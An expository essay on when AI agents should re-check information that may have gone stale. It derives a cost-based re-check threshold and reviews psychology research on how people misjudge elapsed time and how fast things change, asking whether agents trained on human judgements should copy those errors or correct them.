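# Whether AI agents should copy or correct human judgements of stale information

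## How an agent decides whether to look again

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to search the web, query a booking system or run a program on a user's behalf. The information it finds can go stale as prices move, rooms sell out and timetables change. When the user asks another question, the agent can rely on what it found earlier or re-check it by looking it up again, usually with another tool call. People make the same choice many times a day and rarely think about it. Developers have begun to train agents on how people make this choice, although people misjudge both how much time has passed and how fast things change.

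Information is stale if it was true when someone obtained it and is no longer true, so it can be wrong even though nobody made a mistake at the time. In *ERRAND*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) gave an agent notes that were all correct at the start, then let the simulated world change. The agent succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that depended on a note while the notes were still true, and on 6.3% once the facts had changed.

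Suppose a user asks an assistant at 9:00 what a hotel room costs. The assistant queries a booking tool, gets a price of $180 a night and passes it on. At 12:00 the user returns and asks what two nights would cost. The assistant could double the figure it has, or it could query the tool again first.

### Where the agent gets the time

A person who comes back at noon knows, at least roughly, that the morning has gone, but a language model has no clock. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) points out that a model can read a timestamp that someone puts in its instructions but has no access to the time its own output takes. Between messages, the model does not run. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) calls this state "temporal isolation", in which the model can infer the length of the gap only from whatever arrives with the next message. If the noon message carries no time,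 the model cannot distinguish it from one sent at 9:01. Models ignore the gap often enough that *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the TicToc dataset of human judgements, coined the term "temporal blindness" for it.

Agents have no internal clock, but they can use timestamps and clock tools instead, and they rely heavily on them. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to estimate how long a task they had just finished had taken. When the transcript included time cues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without the cues, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 5.38, and those of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by a factor of about 2.6.

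However, an agent can know the time and still fail to use it correctly. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, simulated users who returned to a conversation about an appointment. Four reasoning models sensibly called a clock tool more often when the message gave no date (93.5% of cases) than when it did (17.9%). But 42 of the 92 answers that came after both the appointment date and a clock call still treated the appointment as upcoming. When the software around the model compared the dates itself and stated that the appointment date had passed, the number of answers with this error fell from 73 to 0 across 123 matched pairs. Recognising that a date has passed is easier than judging whether a price is out of date, because it needs no estimate of how fast anything changes. Still, the result suggests that the hotel assistant would do better with the statement "three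 hours since the price lookup" than with two timestamps to subtract. *ChronoState* (2026) takes a more experimental approach, feeding the elapsed time to the model through a hidden channel outside the visible text.

### The rule

The decision depends on three things. Elapsed time, *t*, is the clock time between obtaining information and using it, which is 3 hours here. The change rate, λ, is the average number of times a fact changes per unit of time. Psychologists call it the hazard rate. Suppose the hotel changes its price once every 24 hours on average, so λ is 1/24 per hour.

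Finally, the agent has to compare the burden of looking again, *c*, with the harm of giving a stale answer, *L*. According to *When Should Agents Check External State?* (Di, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a check may involve web access, logging in, several tool calls, further computation by the model and payment to a data provider. The user also has to wait. *L* is the harm to a user who budgets for $360 and then finds that the price of the room has gone up.

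Commercial systems already trade *c* against *L*. In one test in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), OpenAI's search service quoted the old version of a web page in its answers to about 60% of follow-up questions, even though it had fetched the new version while answering. For those outdated answers, the service made fewer search calls, used about a third fewer input tokens (the units of text a model processes) and took less time. It may answer from a stored copy and use the fetch only to refresh that copy for the next question, which would save *c* on the current question but risk *L*.

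The chance that the price has changed follows from λ and *t*. Cut the three hours into 180 minutes. At one change per 1,440 minutes, the chance of a change in any given minute is about 1 in 1,440, so the price survives that minute with probability 1,439/1,440. To be still correct at noon it must survive all 180 of them, which has probability (1,439/1,440)^180, or about 0.882. As the slices get thinner, this product approaches exp(−λt). The chance *p* of at least one change is the remainder:

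p = 1 − exp(−λt)

For the hotel at noon, p = 1 − exp(−3/24) = 0.118. The formula is standard in web crawling, where a search engine decides which stored pages to fetch again. *Modeling Updates of Scholarly Webpages Using Archived Data* (2020) derives it for academic web pages, and *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) uses its complement, exp(−λt), as the chance that a page is still fresh when no other signal of change is available. Under this formula, a price that changes once a day on average has only a 63% chance of changing on a given day, because some days have more than one change and others have none.

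Now compare the options. If the assistant answers directly, it incurs the cost *L* with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *pL*. If it looks again, it pays *c* for certain and its answer is current. It should therefore look again when

pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L

Weather forecasting has used the same reasoning for decades. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learning weather forecasts, applies it as the "cost-loss" model and cites Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). In this model, someone who can pay C to protect against a loss L should do so whenever the chance of bad weather exceeds C/L. This threshold depends only on the ratio of C to L, not on their absolute sizes.

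The re-check threshold, *t\**, is the elapsed time after which looking again is worth its cost. At the threshold *p* equals c/L exactly, so exp(−λt\*) = 1 − c/L. Taking logarithms gives

t\* = −ln(1 − c/L) / λ

Suppose a lookup costs 10 cents and a stale answer costs a dollar, so c/L = 0.1. Then t\* = 24 × 0.105 = 2.53 hours, so the assistant can reuse the 9:00 price until about 11:32 and should look again after that. At noon, answering from memory has an expected cost of 11.8 cents, slightly more than the cost of a lookup.

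A person in the assistant's place, with no clock in view, might feel that about two hours have passed. This estimate is the felt time. At two hours, p = 1 − exp(−2/24) = 0.080, so the expected cost of a stale answer is 8 cents and the person would not look again. The person's reasoning, change rate and costs are all correct, and the only mistake is that the felt time is an hour too short.

Thresholds vary enormously with the inputs, as these values of t\* show:

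| Average time between changes | c/L = 0.01 | c/L = 0.1 | c/L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 4 minutes | 38 minutes | 4.2 hours |
| 24 hours | 14 minutes | 2.53 hours | 16.6 hours |
| 7 days | 1.7 hours | 17.7 hours | 4.9 days |

Elapsed time and change rate enter the formula only as the product λt. A person who knows that three hours have passed but believes that the hotel changes its price every 36 hours also arrives at p = 0.080 and declines to look. Someone who has accurate beliefs about both but minds waiting more, with c/L = 0.15, has a threshold of 3.9 hours and also declines, so an observer can't tell these people apart by their decisions.

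### What the rule leaves out

The formula for *p* requires a constant, known change rate. *Online Learning for Active Cache Synchronization* (2020) notes that the crawling literature widely assumes changes are memoryless, meaning the chance of a change in the next minute does not depend on how long ago the last one happened. Real rates drift, and changes may well follow a schedule, such as a hotel repricing every morning at ten.

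It also treats a change as permanent. If a room goes from $180 to $195 and back again, the recorded price is correct even though the price has changed twice. Wu and colleagues allow for this with a separate rate at which facts revert to their recorded value. If the room price reverted at the same rate as it changed, the chance of a wrong price at noon would be 0.111 instead of 0.118, and the threshold would rise from 2.53 to 2.68 hours. The difference hardly matters over a morning, but it does over a full day, when the chance would drop from 63% to 43%.

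The assumption that costs are known is stronger, because *L* depends on what the user is about to do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent should use the address without checking it for a parcel of routine printed documents, but should confirm it first for a valuable item. The address, its age and its source are the same in both cases, so a score based on the memory alone can't determine whether to check. The paper also shows that a check has value only if it can change what the agent does next. If the noon question were "what price did you quote me this morning?", a new lookup would have no value, however old the figure.

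In practice developers state these costs loosely. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reproduces system prompts (standing instructions to a model) that outsiders extracted from OpenAI's products. One directs GPT-5.3-chat to search for prices and hotels, which is a rough statement about λ. Another directs GPT-4.1-mini to search when the cost of a small mistake or of outdated information is high, which is a rough statement about *L*. Neither includes numbers. Search rates also differ widely between companies. On the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%, and it would be surprising if both rates were close to right. These prompts opened new conversations, however, so the models were weighing what they had learned in training rather than an earlier lookup.

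A lookup can also return a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues prove that when the source is unreliable and the stakes are high enough, it can be best to decline without checking, an option that the simple rule lacks. Even a correct answer can go out of date before it is used. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) points out that a decision counts when someone carries it out. If the assistant re-checks at 12:00 and the user books at 12:40, there is a further 2.7% chance that the price has changed in between.

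The experiments in *ERRAND* suggest that an agent should not re-check constantly, at least when checks compete with the task for its time. An agent that re-checked eagerly, without considering how long checks took, spent 70.7% of its steps on them. It finished 4.5 percentage points behind an agent that weighed the time each check would take and had a cap on checking. Without the cap, the second agent spent only 11.0% of its steps on checks.

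### Matching and correcting

To help an agent handle information that may be stale, a developer can ask people whether it should re-check or answer directly. Each recorded judgement is called a staleness label. Matching means making the agent's decisions agree with these labels. Correcting means basing its decisions on the true elapsed time and change rate where people err.

For most questions, copying human judgements and correcting them lead to the same decision. Almost anyone would re-check a share price after a day, and nobody needs to re-check the radius of the Earth. The decisions differ near the threshold for looking again. If the people who label the hotel conversation feel the three-hour gap as two hours, an agent that copies them answers from memory at noon, while an agent that corrects them looks again. An agent can correct factual errors like this one by using a clock to measure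 the gap and the hotel's records to find how often the price changes. But how much a user minds waiting is a preference, so the person with c/L = 0.15 has made no error for the agent to correct.

Models usually learn from labels through preference-based training, which adjusts a model to favour the responses people preferred in comparisons. For the hotel, people would choose between a response that calls the booking tool and one that answers "$360" straight away. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Cheng and colleagues used on staleness labels. It starts from a frozen copy of the model and, for each response, computes *r*, the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability of producing that response and the frozen copy's. Training then minimises −log σ(β(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ belongs to the preferred response and r₂ to the rejected one, σ is a function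 that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the copy. This makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The true elapsed time can appear in the conversation that the model reads, but the training target is still the human choice, however much time the person thought had passed.

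## How people misjudge the time that has passed

To the person in the hotel example, a three-hour gap felt like two hours. Psychologists have measured errors like this over intervals from less than a second to many years, and people make them in both directions. Someone who underestimates the elapsed time checks again too late and risks giving a stale answer, while someone who overestimates it checks before another lookup is worthwhile.

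### Seconds to hours

People's sense of how long something lasted depends partly on whether they were attending to time while it passed. In a prospective judgement, they know beforehand that they will have to estimate the duration, whereas in a retrospective judgement they find out only afterwards. *Cognitive effects on experienced duration and speed of time* (Nicolaï, Chaumon and van Wassenhove, 2024) describes a long debate over whether the two share a mechanism. One influential view is that prospective judgements rely on attention and retrospective ones on memory. Retrospective judgements are harder to study because, once people have been asked about time, they expect to be asked again.

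Block and Zakay (1997), in *Prospective and retrospective duration judgments*, pooled 20 experiments that directly compared the judgements of people who knew beforehand that they would be asked about time (prospective) with those of people who didn't (retrospective). Prospective judgements were about 16% longer and varied less. Most experiments of this kind use intervals under two minutes, which are much shorter than those that matter for information such as hotel prices. To study longer intervals, Tobin, Bisson and Grondin (2010), in *An Ecological Approach to Prospective and Retrospective Timing of Long Durations*, interrupted 116 video game players at two gaming centres in Quebec City after 12, 35 or 58 minutes. Players who had known they would be asked about time overestimated by 37.5% on average, and the others by 11.5%, so the prospective estimates were 23% longer. In proportion to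 the time played, players overestimated most after 12 minutes.

Someone who looks up a price and then gets on with the morning is not tracking the time, so they can only judge retrospectively how long ago they looked. They will tend to feel that less time has passed than someone who was tracking it, and will wait longer before checking the price again.

*Cognitive Load Affects Duration Judgments* (Block, Hancock and Zakay, 2010) analysed 117 experiments. According to Nicolaï and colleagues' summary, it found that a demanding task shortens prospective estimates of duration but lengthens retrospective ones. After a hard morning's work, someone who had been tracking the time would therefore re-check information later, while someone who had not would re-check it sooner.

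In *Retrospective duration judgments of naturalistic events depend on memories of event boundaries*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people thirty silent videos of everyday activities. Each video lasted 80 seconds and had two to four distinct parts (for washing a car, these were vacuuming the seats, cleaning the window and hosing off the car). Viewers pressed a key whenever one part gave way to the next. In a surprise test that day, and again a week later, they estimated how long each video had lasted, said how many parts it had and drew what they remembered. On the first day they underestimated the videos' length. Over the week they forgot both parts and details, so the researchers could compare changes in each person's memory with changes in their duration estimates. The estimates depended on memory for the boundaries between parts. An earlier study discussed in the paper, in which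 people walked around a campus, also found that remembered details within each part made little difference.

A person who spent the morning in one long meeting may feel that less time has passed since 9:00 than a person who ran six errands does. The first person would then wait longer before checking the hotel's prices again, even though the hotel changes its prices equally often in both cases.

The most comprehensive data on retrospective estimates come from Balcı, Ünübol and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of retrospective timing*. About 24,500 people across Türkiye filled in a booklet of questionnaires at their own pace and wrote down the clock time at the start and the end. Only on finishing did they learn that they also had to estimate how long it had taken. They overestimated durations under about 15 minutes and underestimated longer ones. People who took 8 minutes overestimated by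 nearly 70%, while those who took 90 minutes fell short by about half an hour. The best straight line through the estimates, in minutes, was

felt time = 5.92 + 0.67 × elapsed time

Three hours is twice the longest duration in these data, but if the line held that far, felt time at noon would be 127 minutes, close to the two hours in the hotel example. Felt time would reach the re-check threshold of 2.53 hours at about 12:38, more than an hour late. By then the expected cost of a stale answer would have risen to 14 cents, compared with 10 cents for a lookup. For thresholds of a few minutes, the same line predicts a re-check slightly too early.

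The line describes an average, and individual estimates varied widely around it. Elapsed time accounted for just under half of the variation in the estimates. Many people also rounded to the nearest five minutes. When Balcı and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second, international dataset, they again found that people overestimated short durations and underestimated long ones, but the switch came later than 15 minutes.

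Two other studies found that people overestimate longer durations. Tobin and colleagues had expected their players to underestimate, but even the retrospective group overestimated on average. Hart, Warren and Edwards (2025), in *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days*, suggest that players know time flies during a game and adjust their answers upwards. Their own study compared 33 programming students' estimates of time spent on assignments with keystroke logs. The students overestimated in 78% of cases and reported a median of 1.45 hours for every hour worked, even though most had said they could remember such times. But Hart and colleagues measured time spent working, so a student who forgot to subtract phone breaks would appear to overestimate. Breaks do count towards staleness, since prices change during them too. The Turkish data are the better guide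 to a gap between two messages, though filling in questionnaires differs from going away and coming back.

### Days to years

Over longer gaps, people judge how long ago something happened more than how long a stretch lasted. They can use dates, seasons and other events as clues, but they can still be off by a week or more.

*Evidence for content-dependent timing of real-life events during COVID-19 crisis* (Taub, Abeles and Yuval-Greenberg, 2022) reports a survey of 468 Israeli adults in April 2020, during the country's first lockdown. The survey covered 32 recent news events, 20 about the pandemic and 12 about other subjects. In a pilot study of 51 other people, at least 80% had recognised each event. For every event they knew, survey participants moved a slider between 0 and 90 days to show how long ago it had happened. On average they placed the events 8.5 days too far in the past, with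 an error of 6.6 days for pandemic events and 11.5 days for the others.

The paper gives the standard deviation of the overall error as 1.8 days, which looks like a misprint because the accompanying test statistic implies about 11.8. A balanced subset of 24 events had an average error of 9.5 days and a standard deviation of 11.8. If the errors follow a bell curve with that much spread, nearly a quarter of the participants would have placed the events too recently on average.

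Participants also compared pandemic events with unrelated events that had happened within five days of them. They picked the unrelated event as the older one in 66% of these pairs. On average, they placed the unrelated event 7.4 days further back than the pandemic event, when the true average difference was less than half a day. Anxiety and stress did not predict the errors. Age and the number of children at home correlated weakly with the estimates, but age did not predict them in a regression.

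Taub and colleagues offer four explanations for the difference between the two kinds of event. People may have grouped the pandemic events into a single episode that was still going on. Those events may have left stronger memories, which people take as a sign that something is recent. They may have mattered more to people in lockdown and so felt closer, including in time. Or being in lockdown may have reminded people of the circumstances in which they first heard about the events. The study could not separate these explanations. It also had no ordinary April for comparison, so it does not show that the pandemic caused the general overestimate.

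People who overestimate how much time has passed re-check too early. Suppose a fact changes once every 300 days on average and c/L is 0.1, as for the hotel. The threshold is then 31.6 days, but someone with the average error would look again after 23 days, when a lookup still costs 10 cents and the expected cost of a stale answer is 7.4 cents. The average error may matter less than the difference between events that belong to an ongoing story and events that don't. Two facts learned on the same day can feel about five days apart in age, and the one from an ongoing story feels fresher. If facts in ongoing stories also change faster, people will be slowest to re-check the facts that most need it.

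Forward telescoping, the best-known finding about how people date events, seems to contradict this result. Distant events seem more recent than they were, so someone who learned a friend's address many years ago would underestimate its age and be less inclined to check it. Backward telescoping is the opposite error, and *Memory for time* (2006) found both in the same study: a small backward effect for recent news and a large forward effect for remote news. According to a passage from that paper quoted in Wikenigma's *Telescoping effect*, people made almost no errors on average for events from the last 100 days. They placed events from 100 to 1,000 days ago too far back, and older events too close to the present.

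So the direction of the error depends on the age of the event, but this does not fully reconcile the two studies. The events on the slider were at most about 90 days old, and *Memory for time* found hardly any error at that age. The way people gave their answers may explain part of the difference.

Huttenlocher, Hedges and Bradburn asked people how many days ago events had happened and got answers that were too low. They argued that memory was not biased and that the error arose when people turned a vague memory into a number. People would not go above what they considered a reasonable answer, which cut off the highest estimates. They also rounded to values such as 14, 21, 30 and 60 days, which lie further apart as the numbers grow. Someone who rounds to the nearest of these answers "30" for anything from about 26 to 45 days. Most of that range lies above 30, so the answers are too low on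 average. The Israeli study used a slider, which has no round numbers to choose from, so this effect would be weaker there.

Estimates also depend on whether people think in dates or in lengths of time. In *Memory for time*, people were more accurate when they gave a date ("July 2004") than when they said how long ago something happened ("3 weeks ago"). In *Anchoring on the "Here" and "Now" in Time and Distance Judgments*, LeBoeuf and Shafir found that people gave lower estimates when asked "how many days until" an event than when asked for its date. They suggest that people count outwards from the present but stop too soon. If the same holds for the past, someone who wonders "how many days ago did I check this?" will re-check later than someone who tries to remember the date.

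Some telescoping doesn't involve a distorted sense of time. In *Telescoping is not time compression* (1989), psychologists dated talks given over a two-year period. The size of their errors grew by 0.4 days for every day that had passed, and their dates were shifted towards the middle of the period. If a survey asks which talks took place in the last five months, some people will wrongly include one from six months ago, but nobody can include one that hasn't happened yet. The list therefore contains too many old talks, even if people are as likely to date a talk too early as too late. This is a serious problem for surveys, but it has little bearing on staleness, where a person wonders how old one particular lookup is.

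The pull towards the middle affects judgements of staleness, and it fits the other results better than any fixed rule about recent and distant events. In the Turkish data, people overestimated intervals shorter than about 15 minutes and underestimated longer ones. In *Memory for time*, the switch came at about three years. An interval therefore counts as long or short only in comparison with the others that the person has in mind. If most of the Israeli events lay in the more recent half of the 90-day slider, a pull towards its middle would explain why they seemed older than they were. The pull should also be strongest when people remember least about when something happened. *Memory for the Time of "60 Minutes" Stories and News Events* reports that people could tell the dates of television stories apart if they came from the past month or two, but mostly could not for older stories. People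 who cannot tell the dates apart can do little better than guess a typical age.

### Vierordt's law and the pull towards the middle

Karl von Vierordt reported in 1868 that people overestimate short intervals and underestimate long ones. Psychologists now call this Vierordt's law. They also call it central tendency, because estimates move towards the middle of the range a person is used to. According to *Temporal Context affects interval timing at the perceptual level*, central tendency can distort duration estimates by up to 60%.

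In a typical experiment, a person sees two flashes, then tries to wait for the same interval before pressing a key. Over several hundred trials with intervals from one range, the person learns what to expect. People press too early when an interval of 0.85 seconds is the longest in the range and too late when it is the shortest. The interval is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the other intervals they have experienced.

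The leading explanation is Bayesian, meaning that people combine what they measure with what they already expect and give more weight to whichever is more reliable. A person's internal clock is noisy. If it gives an unusually long reading, the interval may really have been long, or the clock may have run high on this occasion. Because very long intervals are rare, the second possibility deserves some weight, and the best guess lies between the reading and the usual interval. When both the intervals and the clock noise follow bell curves, the best guess is

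estimate = w × reading + (1 − w) × usual interval, where w = S² / (S² + N²)

Here S is the standard deviation of the intervals the person usually encounters, and N is the standard deviation of the clock noise. A noisier clock makes w smaller and the pull stronger.

Suppose the gaps between when someone looks something up and when they use it have a mean of 60 minutes and a standard deviation of 30, and the errors of their internal clock have a standard deviation of 20 minutes. Then w = 900 / (900 + 400) = 0.69, so the best estimate gives 69% of the weight to the clock reading and 31% to the mean gap. A reading of 10 minutes becomes 0.69 × 10 + 0.31 × 60, or about 25 minutes. That is a large error if the gap really was 10 minutes, but the weighting reduces error over all the person's gaps. The raw reading has a mean squared error of 20² = 400, while the weighted estimate has one of 900 × 400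 / 1,300 = 277, which reduces the typical error from 20 minutes to under 17.

The pull is therefore a sensible way to use an imprecise sense of time, and it helps people decide well whether to re-check a fact. When the gap is short compared with the time between changes, the chance that the fact has changed is nearly proportional to the gap. A person who relies on the best estimate of the gap will then decide almost as well as is possible without a clock.

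For simplicity, the example uses the same noise for every gap. But when people attend to time, their errors grow roughly in proportion to the interval, which strengthens the pull on long intervals and weakens it on short ones. Balcı and colleagues found that retrospective estimates instead varied relatively more for short durations, and that this relative variation levelled off after about 30 minutes.

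The Bayesian account also leaves some errors unexplained. People judge sounds to last longer than sights of equal duration, and *Timescale- and Sensory Modality-Dependency of the Central Tendency of Time Perception* points out that earlier Bayesian models cannot produce such a constant error, because the clock in those models is noisy but right on average. Sadibolova and Terhune (2022), in *The Temporal Context in Bayesian Models of Interval Timing*, add that estimates depend on the most recent intervals as well as on the whole range, and that it remains unclear how past intervals shape an estimate.

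The Bayesian explanation is also less certain for everyday gaps than for flashes in a laboratory. Each person in the Turkish study made one estimate and had no earlier trials to learn from, so nobody could have been drawn towards the average of other people's times. Balcı and colleagues suggest that participants may instead have expected a set of questionnaires to take about 15 minutes, though the expectation would have to be considerably longer to fit their second dataset. They propose to test the idea by telling people in advance how long the task usually takes and seeing whether their estimates change accordingly. Until someone does this, the Bayesian explanation of the retrospective errors is plausible but unproven, though the errors appear in both datasets.

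### A remedy for a noisy clock

An agent that can compare two timestamps doesn't need the pull. Its clock noise is zero, so w = 900 / (900 + 0) = 1, and its best estimate is the reading itself. If it had learned to reproduce human estimates, it would give a weight of 69% to the gap it knew exactly and 31% to the human average. Its mean squared error over the same gaps would then be (1 − 0.69)² × 900, or about 85, instead of zero.

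| | Share of the reading kept | Mean squared error (minutes²) |
|---|---|---|
| Person who trusts the raw reading | 100% | 400 |
| Person who allows for a noisy clock | 69% | 277 |
| Agent with timestamps that copies the person | 69% | 85 |
| Agent with timestamps that uses them directly | 100% | 0 |

The copying agent still has a smaller error than the person, so a developer who compared it only with people might be satisfied, but the 85 from the pull is entirely avoidable. The person's error of 277 consists of 192 from clock noise and 85 from the pull. Averaging many people's estimates largely cancels out the noise, but the pull remains as long as they all have the same usual gap in mind.

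Copying this pull can make an agent look up information too often or not often enough. If a price changes once a day on average and c/L = 0.01, the threshold is 14 minutes. After 10 minutes the agent should reuse the price, but it would treat the gap as 25 minutes and look again. For the hotel price at noon, the threshold is 152 minutes, but the agent would treat the 180-minute gap as 143 minutes and answer from memory. A developer could not fix both errors by making the agent more or less cautious overall, because the first requires fewer lookups and the second requires more.

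An agent without timestamps has to guess the gap, often badly, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found. It should lean on what it knows about typical gaps, but how much should depend on how noisy its own guesses are, rather than how noisy a person's are. If the errors in its guesses had a standard deviation of 60 minutes, the best w would be 900 / (900 + 3,600) = 0.2, with a mean squared error of 720. With the human weight of 0.69, the mean squared error would be about 1,810.

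## How people misjudge how fast things change

The chance that something has changed depends on how much time has passed and how often it changes, and a clock corrects only a person's estimate of the first. Suppose someone in the hotel example feels the three-hour gap as two hours and believes that the hotel changes its price every 36 hours, when it really does so every 24. They put the chance of a new price at 5.4%. Checking a clock raises their estimate to 8.0%, but the true chance is 11.8%. A lookup is worthwhile once the chance reaches 10%, so they wrongly answer from memory with or without the clock.

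The re-check threshold is inversely proportional to the change rate, so someone who believes that a fact changes twice as often as it does will re-check it after half the right time, even if they judge elapsed time accurately. Most people could not state a change rate, so psychologists usually infer the rate people assume from their choices.

### Inferring a believed rate from choices

Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, used two tasks. In one, 48 people saw two triangles on a screen and had to decide, on each trial, which triangle had produced a star. The stars were scattered, so one near the middle could have come from either. The chance that the source would switch before each trial was fixed within a block of trials, but ranged from 5% to 95% across blocks. The researchers did not tell participants what the chance was or when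 it would change.

Someone who expects few switches will stick with the old source when a doubtful star appears, while someone who expects many will abandon it. Suppose a person is 95% sure that the left triangle produced the last star. If they expect a switch on 5% of trials, the chance that the left triangle produces the next one is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

If a person was 95% sure of the left triangle and expects a switch on 30% of trials, their probability for the left triangle on the next trial is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.68. Then a star lands slightly to the right, where the right triangle is three times as likely as the left to put one. For the person who expects few switches, the odds on the left triangle fall from 9.5:1 to 3.2:1, so they still choose left. For the person who expects many, the odds fall from 2.1:1 to 0.7:1, so they choose right. The researchers ran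 this calculation over all the trials in a block and found the switching chance that best reproduced the person's choices.

Almost everyone adjusted in the right direction, but by too little. The median slope was 0.40, so when the true chance of a switch rose by 10 percentage points, the believed chance rose by only 4. Believed chances were biased towards 50%, where earlier stars don't help predict the next one. If a typical person's line passes through that point, they treat a source that switches on 5% of trials as if it switched on 32%. Longer exposure did not help, since the slope over the last 200 trials of each block was 0.37. The slope was higher, at 0.56, in blocks that began with feedback after every trial.

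In the other task, 13 people watched a cloud of moving dots that sometimes reversed direction, then reported its final direction. The dots reversed 0.1 times per second on average in one session and 2 times per second in the other. The median believed rates were 0.365 and 1.129, so people responded to a twentyfold difference as if it were threefold. This resembles the central tendency in time perception, where people overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones.

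These figures depend on how the researchers assume people combine evidence. Glaze and colleagues also fitted a model in which old evidence fades, which gave rates of 0.79 and 1.70. Another model, in which belief stops growing once it reaches a ceiling, gave 4.4 and 8.8, both far above the true rates. Both alternatives fitted the choices less well. The true rates differ twentyfold, but the estimated rates differ only twofold to threefold in all three models. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that people respond too little to differences in change rate, but less certain which rates they overestimate and which they underestimate.

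### What the error does to re-checking

A hypothetical example using days instead of seconds can show how such beliefs would affect re-checking. In this example, a stable fact changes on average once every ten days and a volatile one twice a day, and a person misjudges both rates by the same factors as the people who watched the dots. As before, a lookup costs 10 cents and a stale answer costs a dollar.

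| | Stable fact | Volatile fact |
|---|---|---|
| True changes per day | 0.1 | 2 |
| Believed changes per day | 0.365 | 1.129 |
| Right time to look again | 25.3 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Time at which the person looks | 6.9 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Expected cost of a stale answer by then | 2.8 cents | 17 cents |

The person waits less than a third as long as they should before rechecking the stable fact (too short by a factor of 3.65) and 1.77 times as long as they should before rechecking the volatile one. Someone who needed the stable fact constantly for ten days would look it up about 35 times instead of 9 or 10, although it changes on average only once in that period.

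For the stable fact, a clock can make the timing of the lookup worse. If the straight line that Balcı and colleagues fitted to their Turkish data held over many hours, a person without a clock would feel that 6.9 hours had passed only after 10.2 hours. They would still look too soon, since the right time is 25.3 hours, but their slow sense of time would offset part of their error about the rate of change. With a clock, they would look at 6.9 hours. For the volatile fact, a clock helps, because without one the person would wait 3.2 hours instead of 2.2.

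### When people are told the rate

Nobody told the people in these two tasks how often to expect a change. When someone has to learn a rate from a limited number of changes, it is sensible for their estimate to lean towards a typical value, for the same reason that this is sensible with a noisy internal clock. That reason does not apply if they know the exact rate.

In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005), a computer drew coloured balls from a bin that held mostly red ones. Before each of ten draws, it might switch permanently to a bin that held mostly blue ones, and after each draw people estimated the chance that it had switched. Throughout each round, the screen showed the chance of a switch per draw, which ranged from 2% to 20%, and the mix of colours in each bin. In principle, this was enough to calculate the right answer.

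The 40 participants still underused the rate. Wang, Wu and Wu later repeated the experiment with 30 people in a brain scanner and got a similar result (*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*). The table shows the rates that best explain people's estimates in each study.

| True chance of a switch per draw | Rate people acted on, Massey and Wu | Rate people acted on, Wang and colleagues |
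|---|---|---|
| 1% | not tested | 3.7% |
| 2% | 3.4% | not tested |
| 5% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 10.0% | not tested |

In both studies a tenfold difference in the true rate became a difference of threefold or less.

Massey and Wu call this system neglect. People react mainly to the signals they see, which here are the balls, and too little to the system that produces them. The system includes how often changes happen and how informative each signal is. If each bin holds 60 balls of one colour and 40 of the other, a blue ball is weak evidence of a switch, but if the split is 90 to 10, it is strong evidence. People therefore tend to overreact when changes are rare and signals are unclear, and to underreact when changes are common and signals are clear. Massey and Wu suggest that people neglect the system because the signals stand out more.

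One objection is that random mistakes could produce the same pattern. If the right answer is close to 100%, random mistakes will mostly be too low, which looks like underreaction. Massey and Wu ran a second experiment, with 32 people, using sequences of balls for which the right final answer was always close to 40%, 50% or 60%, and the pattern remained. In a third experiment, 50 people only predicted the colour of the next ball. Where switches were rarest and the balls least informative, people first predicted blue when the chance that the bin had switched was only 11% on average. Where switches were most common and the balls most informative, they waited until the chance was 90%. To predict as many balls correctly as possible, they should have started predicting blue at 50% in both cases.

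In brain scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, reflected how sensitive each person was to the change rate, while a separate network reflected how sensitive they were to the informativeness of the balls. The two sensitivities were unrelated, so someone who makes good use of clear evidence may still ignore how often things change. The scans do not show why people underuse the rate. In their assessment published with the study, the editors note that a pull towards the average rate in the experiment, or habits in how people report probabilities, could produce the same estimates.

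Practice helps a little. *Learning to Detect Change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) had 240 people each play twenty rounds with the same bins and rate, and showed them after every round when the switch had happened. Their earnings rose from 84% to 87% of what perfect calculation would have earned. By the last four rounds, people weighted rates of 2% and 5% about correctly but still treated rates of 10% and 20% as lower than they were. Their use of the rate improved significantly only at 20%. If this carries over to re-checking, practice would help most with the facts that change fastest, but people would still re-check them too late.

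People learned least when the feedback was inconsistent, for instance when a red ball often came straight after a blue one and made the blue one look like a false alarm. Feedback on stale information is probably worse in everyday life, where someone who quotes an old price from memory, for example, may never find out that it had changed.

In the bin experiments, people saw a new ball in every period, whereas with a hotel price they get no new information between lookups. People might pay more attention to the change rate when they have nothing else to go on, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

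### Noticing a change and knowing how often to expect one

Other researchers have concluded that people adapt to change very well. *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* (Foucault and Meyniel, 2024) reports that in a 2007 experiment by Behrens and colleagues, and in two later experiments, people updated their beliefs faster in periods with many changes than in periods with none.

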